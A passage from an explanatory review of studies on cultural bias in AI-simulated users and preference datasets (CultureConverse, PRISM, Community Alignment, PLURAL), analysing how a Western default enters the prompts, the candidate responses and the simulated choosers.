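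In another test, the researchers gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a city, such as "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." The error for Indians fell by 7.9 points to 11.0, lower than the original figure for speakers of Standard American English. For Nigerians it barely changed, and for Kenyans it rose by 8.6 points to 24.2. The researchers saw no obvious stereotypes in the conversations that could explain this. Success rates varied by 4 to 7 points between runs of the same simulation, so chance may account for some of the changes. As in the survey studies, naming a country did not reliably make the simulation more accurate.

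### A Singaporean user, turn by turn

A name and a city leave nearly everything about a person open. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CultureConverse*, specify their simulated users in far more detail. Their dataset contains 288,905 conversations between an assistant and users from ten countries in East and Southeast Asia, all played by GPT-5 mini. For one user, the specification looks like this:

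1. **Persona.** She is a Chinese Christian woman from Singapore, aged between 18 and 34. The full set has 348 personas, which combine 58 national and ethnic or religious identities with three age groups and two genders.
2. **Scenario.** A general template about when to start eating at a home meal becomes a dinner for a client from Kelantan, a state in Malaysia. She has a small flat, a wok and a rice cooker. GPT-5 mini fills in these details with the help of Wikipedia passages and, in some scenarios, a list of 962 taboos.
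3. **Plan.** The conversation has three to five stages. She first asks what to cook and mentions Kelantan, the client's Malay title "Encik" and his taste for village-style food. Later she asks how to find out what he eats without bluntly asking whether he is Muslim.
4. **Rule for moving on.** After each reply, the simulated user has to judge whether the advice was relevant, new and specific enough to act on. If it wasn't, she stays with the same question.

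The assistant receives only her messages and has to infer that the guest is probably Muslim and that pork and alcohol are therefore bad ideas. A separate judge, also GPT-5 mini, is given the hidden facts and scores the conversation.

Some of the instructions guard against exaggeration. They ban phrases such as "save face" and "show respect", and they warn that a person's religion does not imply strict observance, so a Buddhist may well eat meat. Other instructions could flatten differences between countries. Before each of her later messages, the simulated user is assigned one of 40 reaction styles, such as doubting the advice or joking about herself. The same 40 styles are used for Japan, Brunei and the Philippines. The prompt instructs the model to adapt the style to the persona, but it contains no data on how often people in each country contradict or joke with an adviser.

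Tan and colleagues recruited 42 annotators, matched to the regions and languages, and collected three sets of ratings for 1,250 conversations. The annotators judged whether each conversation read naturally and whether its scenario was plausible and typical of the community, and they rated the assistant's help. The main purpose was to validate the automatic judge. Across all the ratings, its scores were within one point of the average human score 90.1 percent of the time, while two humans were that close to each other 87.5 percent of the time.

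"Within one point" is a loose standard on a five-point scale, because a judge that always gave a 4 would meet it every time if all the human scores lay between 3 and 5. The judge scored plausibility 0.35 points lower than people did, on average. Across conversations with 18 assistants, its average scores were 3.96 for naturalness, 3.60 for typicality and 3.31 for plausibility.

The ratings show whether local readers find a conversation believable, which is easier to achieve than matching how real users write. A reader could find a simulated shopper who says "thank you" in two messages out of five natural, although real shoppers say it half as often. To detect this kind of error, researchers need conversations by real users with the same goals, as in the shop experiment. *CultureConverse* has none, and Tan and colleagues recommend adding a small set of dialogues written by people. Because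 the dataset has no Western users, it also can't show whether the simulated Singaporeans drift toward Western behavior.

### Advice for users from ten countries

In the audit by Jeripity Venkata, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan, rather than playing them. For every country except the United States, two thirds of the prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India", and the other third indicated the country only through the language. The American prompts were in English and named no country. The ten dilemmas include a newly married woman whose husband and both families expect her to give up her job, an arranged marriage, a manager's bad decision, and a religious festival that clashes with a professional opportunity.

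Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a value derived from the country's World Values Survey answers, so a positive result should mean advice that is more individualist than the country. The average result was 0.76. GPT-5.4 (0.92) and Claude (0.89) scored about twice as high as Gemini (0.46). The largest gaps were for women's careers (1.85), arranged marriage (about 1.8) and unhappy marriages (1.44). The result for challenging a manager was slightly negative (−0.26) because the models tended to recommend caution.

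The survey values measure different things from what the audit assumes. It uses question 71 for attitudes to authority, question 75 for gender roles and question 31 for obedience. In the public catalog of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists question 71 as confidence in the government, and IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists question 75 as confidence in universities. Question 31, according to IHSN, asks whether men make better business executives than women. The gap of 1.85 on women's careers therefore compares advice to a wife with a country's confidence in its universities.

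The comparison between models is still valid despite this mistake, because all three were compared with the same survey values. Adding the published values back to the gaps also gives approximate scores for the advice. On this scale, where 3 is balanced, the scores are about 4.3 for women's careers, 4.2 for arranged marriage and 3.9 for unhappy marriages, but only 3.2 for the religious festival and 3.1 for the manager. The models did favor personal autonomy most in questions of marriage and gender.

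The results by country change more. The audit reports gaps of 1.85 for Nigeria, 0.82 for India, 0.68 for Germany and −0.43 for Japan. The advice itself scored about 3.9 for Nigeria, 3.0 for India, 4.2 for Germany and 3.7 for Japan. The models thus gave Indian users roughly balanced advice and German users the most individualist advice of the four. Nigeria's high score may partly reflect the design, because a third of its prompts named no country and were in ordinary English.

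Even these scores depend on the judges, two models whose ratings correlated at only 0.575. The judges' instructions stated the user's country, so they may have rated the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may share the bias of the models they rated and proposes native speakers as raters. The dilemmas are also worded in favor of the autonomous choice. The married woman says that she does not want to give up her career, and another user says "I genuinely need help" about seeing a therapist. Advisers in Lagos or Delhi might also support these users, but the study did not ask any.

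*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the default answers of 21 models reflect a narrow range of values. This finding matters for simulated users mainly because they choose among candidate responses written by assistants.

### Clay pots and falling leaves

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on a task with no correct answer. They asked it to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in the culture of the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or with no culture named. The sentences covered five concepts, which were time, death, success, family and freedom. The model wrote 20 metaphors for each combination of concept and culture condition, 600 in all, always in English.

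A second model turned each metaphor into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, so that similar metaphors get similar numbers. Chang and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each combination and checked whether the default metaphors were closer to the American ones or to those of another culture:

| Concept | Default closer to the United States than to | Default closer than to the United States to |
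|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | – |
| Success | – | Japan |
| Family | – | – |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

Of the 20 comparisons, six favored the United States, two favored another culture and 12 showed no significant difference. The significant results for success and freedom were the weakest statistically, and with 20 comparisons, one or two such results could be due to chance. The five significant results for time and death were stronger, and all favored the United States.

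These distances may exaggerate how American the default is. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it into the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. For China, most described a leaf falling back to the roots of its tree. The default metaphors had no obvious national symbols, so they would be far from these even if they weren't especially American. Without metaphors by real Americans and Indians, the study can't show whether the distances reflect an American default or just the lack of national symbols.

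Although the prompt told the model to avoid clichés and shallow stereotypes, the model gave nearly every simulated Indian the same thought about death. Indian metaphors for success were more varied, but stepwells, hand-woven cloth and training in classical raga are all conspicuously Indian. A developer who reads a few of these texts could conclude that the model no longer has a Western default, but a group of real Indians, some of them Muslim or Christian, would be unlikely to use the image of a clay pot so often.

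## How the bias enters a preference dataset

To make a preference record, a person or simulated user writes a prompt, candidate responses are generated, nearly always by one or more models, and a person or simulated user then chooses among them. Because of a Western default, the prompts can leave out subjects that matter to people in Lagos or Delhi, the candidates can leave out the answers those people would have preferred, or the simulated user can choose the wrong answer.

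Researchers have studied the candidate responses in preference datasets most closely. When they sampled sets of four English responses from a model in the ordinary way, only 15 percent of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values. Few studies have compared simulated choosers with real people outside the West, and the prompts have received the least attention.

### PRISM and its participants

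*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people talked with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at every later turn. For some conversations, participants had to raise something important to them or something that people in their country disagree about. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a profile of the rater.

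PRISM's tilt toward the United States and the United Kingdom comes from recruitment. The crowd-work platform Prolific could match samples to a census only in these two countries, and required at least 300 people for each. For the rest of the world, PRISM ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to keep the regions similar in size. All participants had to speak English. A developer can give the non-Western ratings more weight, but PRISM's nine Indian participants are too few to represent India however their ratings are weighted.

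### What simulated users choose to talk about

In 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned for a second experiment, reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote new prompts, talked with four models at once and ranked the models. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same experiment. Its persona contained the person's demographics and two texts the person had written, one about their values and one about how an AI should behave.

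The simulated users received the same instructions as real people but raised different subjects. They favored well-worn policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work-life balance. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the United Kingdom. The simulated users' opening messages were also much more alike than those of real people, especially in conversations about emotional well-being.

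If nobody asks about abortion, the dataset contains no comparisons on one of the subjects that best separate countries, however good the candidates and the chooser are. Kirk and colleagues attribute the missing subjects partly to safety training, which makes models less likely to start such conversations. Safety training is a different cause from a Western default, but it removes some of the same evidence. The topic comparison pools people from all 52 countries, so it can't show whether a simulated Indian raises more American concerns than a real one does.

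### Everyday questions and four kinds of answer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, compares the answers people want from a chatbot with the answers models give. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose one of four short responses to each.

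One of the four was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. For the other three, the researchers asked Llama for answers reflecting different values, then picked by hand one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer. For 70 percent of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time.

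The researchers scored each choice as 1 if it was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score on an axis was the average over their choices. Twenty-one models then answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was more or less secular, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer. On responses the researchers had labeled themselves, GPT-4o agreed with their labels 80 to 91 percent of the time.

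People in all five countries were spread widely over both axes. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner, where they matched 41 percent of human preferences. To get this figure, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model had on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.6 and 0.7, a person with 0.65 and 0.8 would count as matched, but a person with 0.65 and 0.5 would not. The figure is therefore not the share of choices that a model would get right. The remaining 59 percent of people wanted answers more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's average answers.

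The 41 percent leaves out every occasion on which someone chose Llama's default answer, and people chose it often:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Even in India, participants chose the default more often than the 25 percent expected from random choice among four options. But Americans chose it far more often, as one would expect if the model's ordinary answers suit them best. Translation may explain some of the gap, since Llama wrote the answers in English and people translated them for the French, Italian and Brazilian participants and half of the Indian ones.

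After the default answer was excluded, the remaining choices looked much alike across the five countries. The two axes separate countries well on survey questions about God or abortion, but hardly at all on requests for travel tips or help with writing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday prompts are less political. Excluding the default answer may also have hidden part of the difference, because it removed most of the Americans' choices and only about a third of the Indians'. Under either explanation, a simulated Indian user who always picks the traditional answer would be as inaccurate as one who never does.

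### Why four independent answers are so similar

Most preference datasets sample each candidate separately, so the model writes its fourth answer without seeing the first three. Suppose that any single answer has a probability p of being traditional. The chance that a set of four contains at least one is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

If p is 4 percent, coverage is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 percent, which is the average Zhang and colleagues measured for traditional answers. They measured 30 percent for survival-oriented answers, which corresponds to a p of about 8.5 percent. To reach 60 percent coverage with a p of 4 percent, a developer would need 23 answers per prompt, far more than a person can compare. The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every prompt, but if a model never writes a traditional answer to a particular prompt, sampling more answers will not produce one.

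Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because an answer can be worded differently and still express the same values. Coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. Sampling from several models helps only if the models tend to express different values. If each of the 21 models has the same 4 percent chance of writing a traditional answer, four answers from four different models have the same 15 percent coverage as four answers from one model.

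Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all the candidates in a single reply, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model bases each answer on the instruction and the answers it has already written, so a traditional answer becomes more likely after a secular one. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling. Coverage rose from 15 to 60 percent for traditional answers and from 30 to 53 percent for survival-oriented ones, with no loss for secular or self-expressive answers.

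The instruction doesn't mention religion, family or security, so the models had to supply these values themselves. They can evidently write such answers but rarely do so by default. Similarly, forecasting prompts brought out knowledge about countries that role-play prompts did not.

Even with the new instruction, 40 percent of the sets lacked a traditional answer and 47 percent lacked a survival-oriented one. Coverage also doesn't measure quality, so a clumsy or stereotyped religious answer counts as much as one a believer would welcome. If religious Indians reject the clumsy answer and choose a secular one, the dataset will record a secular preference they may not have. The five-country survey can't rule this out, because researchers selected its answers by hand.

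Prompting in different languages may also add variety. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models' answers stayed mostly secular and self-expressive, but in Hindi some models' answers moved toward traditional and survival values. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, its English response praised civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi response emphasized free access, neutrality and saving time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could generate candidate responses in several languages and translate them back, but they did not test this.

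### Training without the missing answers

To test whether the candidate answers limit what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of PRISM. All three use the same opening prompts, but the candidates come from Llama 3.3 70B sampled independently, from PRISM's original 21 models, or from Llama instructed to represent diverse values. GPT-4o then chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, so the selection criterion was the same for all three versions. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B expressed the value more strongly after training on these choices, using a common preference-tuning method, than before. A result of 50 percent means no change.

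| Value to be learned | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Training for traditional values had no effect when the candidate responses were sampled independently from one model. When all four candidates are about equally secular, the most traditional one barely differs from the rest, and when GPT-4o rated candidates as tied, the winner was arbitrary. Sampling from twenty-one models worked somewhat better than sampling from one for traditional and survival values, but much worse than sampling from one model with the right instruction.

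GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the trained models may have learned GPT-4o's idea of traditional values rather than that of any real community. This affects all three columns, so the comparison between them largely holds. The advantage of diverse candidates also had an exception, since they did not help the 8B model express survival values when it was given ten example choices in the prompt instead of being trained.

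### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to build a new dataset, Community Alignment, with people from the five countries they surveyed. In the first turn, annotators chose among one default answer and three responses written to represent diverse values. In later turns, all four responses represented diverse values.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
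| Countries | 75 countries of birth | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Source of first candidates | up to four of 21 models, sampled independently | Llama 3.3 70B, mostly with the diversity instruction |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | none | 2,582 |

The last row matters for any dataset meant to be pluralistic. In PRISM, each prompt has one annotator, so a difference between two people's choices may come from the different responses they saw. In Community Alignment, several people judge the same four responses, so the dataset shows how they disagree about them.

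India has the largest group, with 1,192 annotators, but 69 percent of them are men, 74 percent are under 35 and about 82 percent have completed a post-secondary degree. All annotators needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. There is also a smaller Indian group of 775 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but about 74 percent of them have degrees too. The rice farmer in PLURAL's record, who never finished primary school, could hardly have taken part. Real annotators can therefore also make a country look better educated, and so perhaps more Western, than it is.

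Llama also influenced what people compared. It drafted the 1,146 ready-made prompts in English, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. Llama's instructions excluded subjects including politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. Annotators later wrote their own prompts, which could cover these subjects, but Llama still wrote every candidate response, including those meant to express traditional Indian values. The dataset includes no African, Middle Eastern or East Asian countries.

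### Simulated choosers and the people they play

When a simulated user chooses the preferred response, a developer needs to know whether the real person would have chosen the same one. An early testbed for this use, *PERSONA* (2024), based its simulated people on US census data. Its human checkers role-played each persona and picked the answer they thought such a person would prefer. Even when the checkers and the model agree, both could be wrong about what a real person would choose.

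*PRISM-X* provides a much better test because it compares each simulated user with the actual participant. Across 1,855 trials, GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite of the four models 40.1 percent of the time when it read the participant's conversations, and 32.3 percent of the time when it held its own conversations first. Guessing would give 25 percent. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 68.8 percent of the time, which is a demanding standard because they gave both in the same session.

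The simulated users ranked the four models almost correctly overall, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and human results. A developer who checks only which model wins could therefore conclude that the simulated users work well, although most of their individual choices are wrong. Each correlation is also based on only four data points, one per model. And because the accuracy figures average over people from 52 countries, they don't show whether GPT-4o simulates Indians less accurately than Britons.

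The order of the options strongly affected GPT-4o's rankings. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best 44.9 percent of the time and the last one 7.2 percent. Real people ranked the model in each position best between 23 and 29 percent of the time. If a developer always lists the default answer first, a simulated Kenyan will appear to prefer it. Shuffling the order prevents this, but the position effect then acts as noise that pulls every preference toward an even split. This flattens the measured differences between countries that disagree strongly.

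Few studies directly compare country personas acting as judges with real people from a non-Western country. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does so using images. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, answered evaluative questions about 626 generated images of American and Chinese food, clothing and buildings on a scale from 1 to 5. Such judgments can vary by culture. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many Chinese. Six models, three American and three Chinese, rated the same images with no persona, an American persona or a Chinese persona.

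The models' ratings were closer to the Chinese annotators' ratings than to the American annotators'. On Chinese images, their average error was 0.94 points against the Chinese ratings and 1.83 against the American ones. This is the opposite of Western drift, and it likely happened because the models seldom gave low ratings. Only 6 to 16 percent of their ratings were 1 or 2, and when the two groups disagreed about an image, the Chinese annotators usually rated it higher.

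Personas moved the ratings in the right direction but not far enough. On Chinese images, five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese annotators even when playing an American. Adding detail to the persona or changing the language made almost no difference. The study is limited evidence about preference data because it had only ten annotators and included no choices between responses. A reluctance to give low ratings may matter less when a model has to choose between two answers, because it affects both. But the study shows that a judge's general habits can look like sympathy for one culture, and that a persona may not override them.

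### Judges without a persona

Other studies compare annotators with models that aren't given a persona, which shows the defaults a model starts from when it simulates a person's choices. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether an AI in short written scenes was showing behavior such as political bias or stereotyping. On four of the 11 questions the scenes were based on, majorities in different countries gave opposite answers. For instance, annotators in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere. A judge that applies one standard to all 12 countries will therefore misrepresent some of them.

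Ayad and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as their judge, and it matched the majority label 67.7 percent of the time. Models agreed most with the countries whose annotators agreed most with one another, including Nigeria. Low agreement with a country can therefore reflect disagreement among its people as well as a failure of the model. With five annotators per country, even the majority label is uncertain.

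*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that its model judge agreed on helpfulness with a Korean and a Chinese native speaker about as well as with an English one. The agreement scores were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.66, respectively, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study had only one annotator per language, each making roughly 100 comparisons. Also, people from different countries can often agree on which of two answers is more helpful, unlike whether a wife should give up her career.

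*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that four small models' judgments of online content were least like those of young men from Sub-Saharan Africa and most like those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This apparent Western default may come more from the datasets than from the models, because the results were nearly identical for all four models and changed with the dataset used to profile them.

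A model can also overrate how well an answer suits a culture. In *DIWALI* (2025), model judges rated the cultural relevance of texts adapted for India 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than human evaluators did. The paper suggests that the models give too much credit for superficial changes, such as replacing a name. A model simulating an Indian user might, if it has the same weakness, prefer American advice with an Indian name added to advice that an Indian family would find familiar.

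Newer methods can bring simulated opinions closer to real ones. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) divides a country into groups by age, gender, religion and other attributes, has a model write several viewpoints for each group, and averages the answers. For Qwen3-14B on GlobalOpinionQA, this reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance to real national answers to 0.28, from 0.41 when the model was given only the country's name. Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by population share, so some of the gain may come from averaging many different views rather than from representing the country accurately. The paper tests the method on survey answers, and it remains open whether it would improve choices among candidate responses. PLURAL derives its preferences from real survey answers instead of using simulated choosers.

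### How the errors multiply

In an invented example that combines missing candidates with a biased chooser, a developer collects 1,000 comparisons for a country where people choose the traditional answer 60 percent of the time when one is offered. The simulated users choose it only 40 percent of the time. With ordinary sampling, 150 of the comparisons include a traditional answer, and with the diversity instruction, 600 do.

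| Sets with a traditional answer | Traditional choices by real people | Traditional choices by simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | 60 |
| 600 | 360 | 240 |

If every set contained a traditional answer, real people would choose it 600 times. Ordinary sampling includes that answer in the set for 15 percent of these choices, or 90. Simulated users choose it in two thirds of those 90 cases, so 60 traditional choices, a tenth of the original 600, reach the dataset. Replacing the simulated users with real people would add 30 traditional choices, and improving the candidates would add 180. Doing both would add 300, which is 90 more than the two separate gains combined, because real people could then choose from all the additional sets.

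Better candidates also make the chooser's bias matter more. The simulated users' bias results in 30 fewer traditional choices when 150 sets are usable, and 120 fewer when 600 are. A developer who adopts the diversity instruction but keeps the simulated users will have a much better dataset, but it will still understate traditional preferences by a third.

The prompts can add a third factor. If simulated users raise the relevant subjects only half as often as real people do, and traditional answers appear only on those subjects, the 60 choices fall to 30.

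Traditional answers made up 6 percent of all choices, so someone who looks only at the totals might conclude that people in this country rarely want them. Among the sets that contain a traditional answer, the figure is 40 percent. That is still too low, but the remaining error comes only from the chooser. Publishing both numbers would show how much of a dataset's apparent secularism comes from its candidate answers.

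The coverage figures in the example are real averages for English answers to everyday prompts, but the 60 and 40 percent are made up. Community Alignment could help replace those two percentages with measurements. Where enough Indian annotators judged the same four responses, researchers could show those responses to simulated Indians in random order and compare how often each group chose the traditional answer.

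## Preference data built from real survey answers

PLURAL uses a real person's survey answers, instead of a simulated user, to choose between two responses. Agarwal and colleagues turned the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference records, and the models they trained on these records came closer to the measured values of five non-Western countries. But the five models were nearly alike and kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the real countries, so much of the improvement may not be specific to any country.

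### A Brazilian respondent, step by step

The survey answers come from the joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study for 2017 to 2022. One respondent is a Brazilian woman in her fifties who has a lower secondary education and lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. Turning her answers into preference records took four steps.

The researchers first sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions using a scheme by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. They kept the prescriptive beliefs, which concern how people ought to behave or what they should aim for, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and personal convictions and practices, such as belief in God and attendance at religious services. Such answers don't determine what an assistant should recommend, but leaving them out removes some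 of the largest differences between countries. Two coders agreed on how to classify 79.7 percent of the groups. The final set has 41 groups, including six that neither coder initially marked as prescriptive.

The researchers then drew 100 respondents from each country, matching the population's mix of sex, age and education. In 99 percent of simulated draws of this size, fewer than five of the 100 people would have had to change demographic groups for a perfect match. A hundred people is still a small sample for measuring opinions, since the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a view that half the country holds. The 20 countries include the United States, Germany, Sweden, China, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe, but no Arab country. The same method would work for all 92 countries and territories in the survey.

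In the third step, a language model received the woman's demographic details, one group of questions and her answers, and wrote five records for that group. In one, she works in a factory that has had two accidents in a month, and she asks whether to join an unofficial strike for safer conditions. The preferred response advises her to stay out of it, and the other urges her to join. Her published profile doesn't include an occupation, so the model probably invented the factory and the accidents.

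The fourth step expanded each short response into the kind of answer an assistant would give. The preferred one warns that she could lose the job her family depends on if she strikes, and recommends a complaint to the personnel department or a safety agency. The other argues that management can't fire everyone and suggests that she talk to her coworkers about a plan. GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 each wrote some of the text, all in English. With 2,000 people, 41 groups and five records per group, the total should be 410,000, but the paper gives roughly 500,000.

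### What the survey answer leaves open

The woman's answers determine which side the preferred response takes, and the models supply everything else, including the reasons. She may have said she would never join such a strike because she fears for her job, respects authority or distrusts the organizers. The record attributes the first reason to her. Nothing in it is specific to Brazil, so the same exchange could come from a factory in Ohio.

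Converting survey answers into preference pairs can make mild opinions look strong. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) points out that survey answers are positions on a scale, not rankings of two texts. The instructions for PLURAL told the models to argue strongly for the respondent's answer and avoid sounding neutral. Someone who slightly disapproves of divorce can therefore end up with the same pair of responses as someone who condemns it.

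Agarwal and colleagues did not ask survey respondents which response they would prefer. The closest evidence comes from *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, in which 65 Vietnamese people answered the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and then made choices in 30 dilemmas that a model had written from those questions. Survey answers were significantly related to choices for six of the ten questions. The correlations were 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority and 0.57 for homosexuality, but trust correlated in the opposite direction, at −0.30. The question about signing petitions, the closest of the ten to a question about strikes, had a correlation of only 0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few people.

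In the four Asian communities they studied, Yao and colleagues found that a person's questionnaire profile only weakly predicts which values that person puts first in a concrete situation, and that these priorities can reverse from one topic to another. They criticize synthetic data conditioned on value profiles because it records a model's simulation instead of a community member's judgment. This criticism applies only partly to PLURAL, because a real person's answer sets the direction of each record, but it does apply to the step from the answer to the scenario.

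### Checks on the records

Agarwal and colleagues read 50 records and judged that 98 percent followed the respondent's answers. Some included convincing local details, such as the Japanese idea of *meiwaku* (causing trouble for others) and Brazilian job-search sites. Others had mistakes, including Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Only 3.3 percent of 150,070 pairs of prompts written for respondents with similar backgrounds and values were close in meaning, so the models did not simply reuse a few stories.

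To test whether national differences survived in the synthetic records, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a respondent came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4 percent of the time using the original survey answers. For the synthetic records, the researchers turned each response into an embedding, subtracted the dispreferred response's embedding from the preferred one's, and averaged the differences for each respondent. The classifier was right 78.0 percent of the time using these averages, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

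The subtraction removes local details that appear in both responses, such as a city's name, but not a national stereotype that appears only in the preferred one. Because the models were given each respondent's country when they wrote the records, some of the 78 percent may reflect stereotypes of Brazilians. Giving the models the same survey answers with the wrong country, as Wang did with European respondents, would show how much. The classifier also can't rule out Western drift, because it might still tell the five countries apart if the values expressed for all of them had moved halfway toward American ones.

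Another check compared how much respondents within each country differ from one another in the survey and in the records. Agarwal and colleagues measured the distance between every two respondents and divided it by the average for its dataset. The two sets of scaled distances had a mismatch of only about 5 percent. But the division hides any narrowing that shrinks all distances by the same proportion. If three distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the survey and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the records, both sets become 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The check therefore shows that no country lost much more variation than the others, but the records as a whole could still be too uniform.

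### Training one model per country

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries, on about 18,000 records each. They used direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning that compares the model with its original version. For each record, training increases the quantity

β × [log(p₁ / q₁) − log(p₂ / q₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model in training gives the preferred and dispreferred responses, q₁ and q₂ are the original model's probabilities, and β is a constant set to 0.1. A tone that both responses share tends to raise both ratios, so its effect tends to cancel out and the model mainly learns how the responses differ.

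To test the models, the researchers used a different source of human values. GLOBE is a study of more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies, published in 2004, which scores each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and power distance (the acceptance of unequal power). Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, turned it into a test for language models with 100 open questions per dimension. One asks whether employees' bonuses should depend on merit or be equal for everyone in the same role. People wrote 90 of the 900 questions and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the PLURAL experiments, GPT-5 Mini scored every answer, and the error for a country is

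error = (1/9) × the sum, over the nine dimensions, of |model's average score − country's score|

Training on PLURAL reduced the error for all five countries, by between 15.7 percent for Japan and 27.7 percent for India. Telling the original model which country the user was from reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent. Adding the country's actual GLOBE scores to the prompt often didn't help, even though those scores were the target values. Training on Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, helped for India but not for Brazil.

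Even after training, the Indian model's average score was almost one point away from India's on each dimension. Some of that distance may come from a mismatch between the training data and the test. PLURAL's records represent the whole population, including farmers who never finished primary school, but the test compares the model with middle managers, whose answers are now more than 20 years old. Even a perfect model of the Indian public would therefore probably show some error.

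The judge, GPT-5 Mini, is another source of uncertainty. It also wrote part of the training data, so it may recognize a value most easily when the text expresses it as GPT-5 Mini would. Its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but all three could share the same errors. Karinshak and colleagues did compare their scoring method, which combined the scores of four other models, with human ratings. It was off by 0.64 points on average across 72 test answers. Averaging over 100 questions reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

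### Real answers against invented personas

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the training would work as well with people that models had made up. They took about 1,300 India-related descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas, and had the same models write preference records for them in the same two stages. They then trained Llama on about 5,000 of these records and, separately, on 5,000 Indian records from PLURAL.

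| Training data | Error against India's GLOBE scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 records from invented personas | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| 5,000 PLURAL records | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| All PLURAL records for India | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With the same amount of data, real survey answers reduced the error by more than twice as much as model-generated answers did. This is the best available evidence that real answers contribute something that model-generated ones do not, although it covers only one country and one base model.

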